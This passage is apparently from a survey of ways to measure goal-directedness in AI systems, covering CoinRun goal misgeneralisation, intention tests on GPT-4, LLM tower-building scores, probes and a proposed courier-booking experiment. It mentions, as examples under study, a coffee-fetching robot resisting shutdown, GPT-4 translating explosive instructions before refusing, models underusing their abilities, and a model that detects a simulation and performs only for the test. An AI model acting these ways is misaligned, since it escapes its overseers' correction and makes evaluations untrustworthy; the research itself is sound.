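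Investigators can use predictive power to compare only the frames they have thought of, and all of those may leave out the outcome a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can then be misleadingly low. They also show that a system scores at least as high for the variables between its actions and the outcome as for the outcome itself, which offers some protection. An investigator who doesn't know a recommender's ultimate goal could therefore measure how goal-directed it is towards its users' immediate reactions. But the closer the chosen variables are to the system's own actions, the easier it is for any consistent policy to score highly, so a high score may not reveal a real goal.

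## Tests on trained networks and language models

The people who choose a network's reward may not know which goal the network has learned, because several outcomes can occur together throughout training. The software mouse that learned to follow a lamp instead of the cheese was an invented example. Researchers have also produced real examples and tried several ways to find out what a trained system pursues.

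### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 given only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

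Before the coin moved, "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all predicted the same behaviour. The network's behaviour after the move was evidence against "reach the coin". To distinguish between the other two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The network went through it and continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. The network was an actor-critic system, and its critic predicted the most reward just to the left of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor had learned from the critic during training, but the two responded to different features once the levels changed.

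Other games separated other pairs of goals. When a network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another network was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

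More varied training reduced the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

The results with varied training suggest that the original network would have learned to pursue the coin if training had continued in the new levels. Like the mouse that followed the lamp, it therefore pursued its trained goal only if we treat the network and its training as one system.

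A further question is whether a frozen policy that always goes right has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. They tried the comparison in a small grid, where a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. They did not calculate this for CoinRun, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments. The claim that the CoinRun network competently pursued another goal therefore rests on their judgement of how it played.

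### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another way to test whether a system acts to bring about an outcome is to guarantee that outcome and see whether the system still acts. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire even if the car were going to burn regardless.

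The mouse on the ice gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it aims right and 0.30 if it aims left. Suppose the experimenter ensures that the mouse gets the cheese in exactly the trials where aiming right would have succeeded, wherever it actually aims. Aiming left then also gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so the mouse intended to get the cheese. Suppose instead that aiming right also rings a bell, and the experimenter makes the bell ring wherever the mouse aims. Aiming left still gets the cheese with probability only 0.30, so ringing the bell was a side effect.

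The full definition separates intention from luck by guaranteeing the outcome in as few situations as possible. A mouse that aims right can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, with probability 0.675, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, with probability 0.025. Its total chance is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it aims left. Guaranteeing the cheese only in the more common situation raises the value of aiming left to 0.975, which exceeds the value of aiming right. Guaranteeing it only when the mouse slips raises the value to 0.325, which does not. The mouse therefore intends to get the cheese on the right, and is lucky when it slips and finds cheese on the left.

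Unlike Kenton and colleagues' outcome cut, this test does not separate ends from means. Fixing the mouse's position makes aiming left as good as aiming right, so the mouse also intends to reach the right-hand square. Ward and colleagues want this result because AI safety researchers worry about what a system will do as a means to its goal. In one of their examples, a robot that has to fetch coffee intentionally resists being switched off because it could not otherwise finish the task.

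Applying the definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and concludes that the system intended it if the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change and takes the original action only if it is strictly better than the alternative. The last condition matters because guaranteeing an outcome often makes several actions equally good. A mouse that breaks ties in favour of aiming right would keep aiming right once the cheese was guaranteed, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had not been after the cheese. The test is more reliable when the action has a downside, as lighting a fire does.

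Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. They conclude that the original network did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it. They also conclude that a network with more varied training did intend to get the coin. This is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues describe placing the coin randomly, which does not guarantee that the network will get it. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check every combination of outcomes, which the definition requires.

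Ward and colleagues then tried the test on the language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model stopped hinting at the word once the user had said it, but continued when the user said "apple" instead. This control suggests that the model was not merely reacting to the mention of a fruit.

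In a third case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues question this result. They suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The same could be true in the ambulance case, and ruling it out would take many runs rather than single conversations, along with control sentences that mention the same things without guaranteeing anything.

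### Ability and its use

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

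A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

They use separate, smaller tasks to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. In one of their main tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure a block as often as it likes. In the smaller task, it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate which tower the model would build if its height estimates were as good as in the smaller task.

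With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose that a model's estimates in the smaller task are good enough for a tower of 17.3 cm, but it actually builds towers of 16.6 cm on average. Its score is

(16.6 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) ≈ 0.70

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to plan two towers of nearly equal height using the blocks, which tests whether it will think through enough arrangements. In a third task, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions change at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

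The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which was more than the actual height of any block in the experiment.

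A longer conversation can also make a model perform worse, but the researchers report that length did not explain the decline. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling followed a similar order, except among the Gemini models. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened them. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

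The score depends on how the researchers measure ability. A model that also made little effort in the smaller tasks would appear less able than it is, and its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which their results support without proving. They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. If its developer trained it to finish quickly and keep its answers short, taking few measurements could serve those goals instead. The study covers one simple environment and leaves out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The models it tested are also several generations old, so its ranking is little help in choosing between current ones.

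Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that measuring ability separately could, in theory, help with cases like the mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. But every policy gets the same result there, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined. Using the score also means assuming that the system is working towards something. A fixed program that measured each block a hundred times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1, even though it would still stack the two tallest if the task changed to building the shortest tower.

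### Probes and the examples they learn from

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to judge how a policy probably arose. They compare three methods of choosing a policy: at random, from those nearly optimal for a random reward function, and from those nearly optimal for a reward function with rewards in only a few places. They count policies from the third method as the most goal-directed because a good policy has to look further ahead when rewards are sparse. To score a policy, they divide its probability under the more goal-directed of two methods by its probability under the other. If both methods are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives the more goal-directed one a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

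They first generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them, and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Policies with high scores did this less often and kept more states within reach.

For language models, they replaced sparse rewards with sparse training signals. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, training some on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and others on one or ten random tokens. A probe trained on one set of problems and tested on another gave the one-token copies the highest probability of sparse training, followed by the ten-token copies and then those trained on every token.

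This result shows that the sparsity of training leaves a recognisable trace, but the trace's connection with goals is doubtful. An agent trained on a sparse reward needs foresight when its early actions determine whether it ever gets the reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier tokens are already in the text, so the model cannot choose them to make a later token easier to predict. Xu and Rivera say only that the two kinds of sparsity are analogous.

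Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general objection. Researchers train a probe on examples of systems they consider goal-directed and hope that it will generalise. The probe therefore reflects their view of which systems have goals, and if that view is wrong, a more accurate probe will reproduce the error more closely. Researchers could instead label their examples using an independent test, such as whether each system adapts when its actions have different effects. The probe would then be a quick substitute for that test, and they could check it on systems that were not among its training examples.

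### A maze, a key and a map inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. The model chose optimal moves less often in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

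One comparison comes close to changing what an action achieves. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in all of its runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of its tendency to pick up the key therefore depended on the key's use. The useless key still seems to have distracted the model, since 75% of its mistaken moves without the door went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

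The map showed whether there was a door, so one could describe the model's behaviour as a single policy that responds to maps. The same ambiguity arose for programs that learn within a session. The experiment also removed an obstacle without changing how any action worked. A stricter version would leave the map unchanged, tell the model that this key does not open this door, and provide another way through.

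The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. Their best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

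This conclusion needs a comparison with chance. There are only four moves, and often more than one is best, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by coincidence. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true map slightly better than the reconstructed one. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

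A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the tokens for the map or the token just before the move. Replacing activity in a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers describe the causal link between the internal map and the behaviour as an open challenge.

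### What current evaluations count as adapting

*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent, sorts existing evaluations under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The goal-directed behaviour heading includes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, initiative, commitment over time and coherence. A system scores 3 for purpose if it keeps its goal despite distractions, and 4 for foresight if it reliably predicts the outcomes of several possible courses of action.

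Several of these measures resemble the causal test but assess something different. One measure of robustness divides a system's success rate after a change to its environment by its success rate before. If a tool's output gets a new layout, for instance, and success falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. Such changes leave the meaning of the information the same, so a good system should keep working towards the same result. In the causal test, the same action leads to a different result, so a system that carries on as before fails. A measure of adaptability in the survey is closer to the causal test, since it requires a system to recognise that an approach has failed and change its strategy. But changing strategy after a failure does not by itself show which outcome the system is pursuing.

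### A counterfactual test for a deployed agent

This design is derived from Kenton and colleagues' definition and is not a published experiment. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to book couriers. The shop's instructions say that parcels should arrive on time, that a late parcel is as bad as a £10 expense, and that the model should avoid unnecessary costs. For each parcel, the model requests either courier A, which is free, or courier B, which adds a £1 fee to the request. Investigators want to know whether the model chooses couriers so that parcels arrive on time.

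They run a copy of the model with the same instructions and simulated tools, so no real parcel is at risk. They change how reliable the couriers are and what happens when the model requests one. In some conditions, the booking tool sends the courier the model did not request. In others, it ignores the request and picks a courier by tossing a coin. In the last condition, the shop's own van delivers every parcel on time, whichever courier the model requests.

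| On time: A, B | Effect of a request | Expected cost of requesting A | Expected cost of requesting B | Better request | Courier with better record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | sends that courier | £1 | £5 | A | A |
| 60%, 90% | sends that courier | £4 | £2 | B | B |
| 90%, 60% | sends the other courier | £4 | £2 | B | A |
| 60%, 90% | sends the other courier | £1 | £5 | A | B |
| 90%, 60% | none, coin toss | £2.50 | £3.50 | A | A |
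| 60%, 90% | none, coin toss | £2.50 | £3.50 | A | B |
| 60%, 90% | none, van delivers | £0 | £1 | A | B |

In the second row, for example, requesting B costs £1 for the fee and an average of £1 for late parcels. The last column shows the answers of a system that simply names the courier with the better record. It would look goal-directed in the first two rows but give the wrong answer in four of the other five.

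The first four rows test whether the model's policy responds to the effects of its requests. The two coin-toss rows apply the action cut, so a model whose goal is on-time delivery should stop responding to the couriers' reliability. A strict action cut would also remove the £1 fee, but these rows keep it to give the model a reason to stop naming the more reliable courier. Without the fee, the two requests would be equally good, and the model might go on naming that courier out of habit. The last row applies Ward and colleagues' test. If the model requests B in the second row and A in the last, it was paying the fee to get parcels delivered on time.

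The model might pursue punctuality only because customers give better ratings for it. To test this, investigators apply the outcome cut by making ratings independent of when parcels arrive, then repeat the first two rows. If the model still switches from A to B, it is not pursuing punctuality only for the ratings.

The model must be able to find out about each change before it chooses. In half of the sessions, investigators describe the change without recommending a response, for example by saying that the tool now sends the other courier. In the rest, they provide a log of recent bookings from which the model can infer the change. A log for the second row might show that A was on time for 12 of 20 parcels and B for 18 of 20. In a control condition, they make the change but provide no information about it. The model should then behave as before. If it doesn't, something else in the set-up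 has revealed the change.

Because a language model's answers vary between sessions, investigators measure its policy as the share of sessions in which it requests B. With 50 new sessions in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two shares is at most 0.10. A rise from 10% to 80% would be clear evidence of adaptation, but a rise from 40% to 50% would not. Investigators should decide in advance what pattern counts as adaptation. A reasonable criterion is a high share in the second and third rows and a low share in the other five, whether the information comes from a description or a log. A model that meets only part of this criterion, for example by adapting to changes in reliability but not to a reversed tool, has a narrower ability to adapt.

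A model that fails may have misunderstood the change or may be unable to work out the costs. Following Everitt and colleagues, investigators can give separate copies the same information and ask only which request would be cheaper. If those copies answer correctly but the working model does not switch, misunderstanding and inability are unlikely explanations. The model may also react to wording, as GPT-4 may have done when the user named the explosive, so investigators should rephrase each description, swap the couriers' names, and add control sentences that mention the couriers without changing anything relevant.

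A model that passes might still be relying on answers it learned from similar problems in training. Testing unusual combinations of changes makes this less likely but can't rule it out, and the causal definition doesn't specify how the model must reach its answer. The result also covers only the outcomes that the investigators thought to include. For example, a model that booked couriers to please its developers would pass every condition in the table if the developers wanted parcels delivered on time.

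The model would also pass if it detected the simulation and its goal was to do well in the test. Delivering on time would then be a means to that goal, and the model might behave differently with real parcels. Investigators can reduce this risk by also observing how the deployed model responds when a real courier becomes less reliable, although they would have less control over what else changed at the same time.
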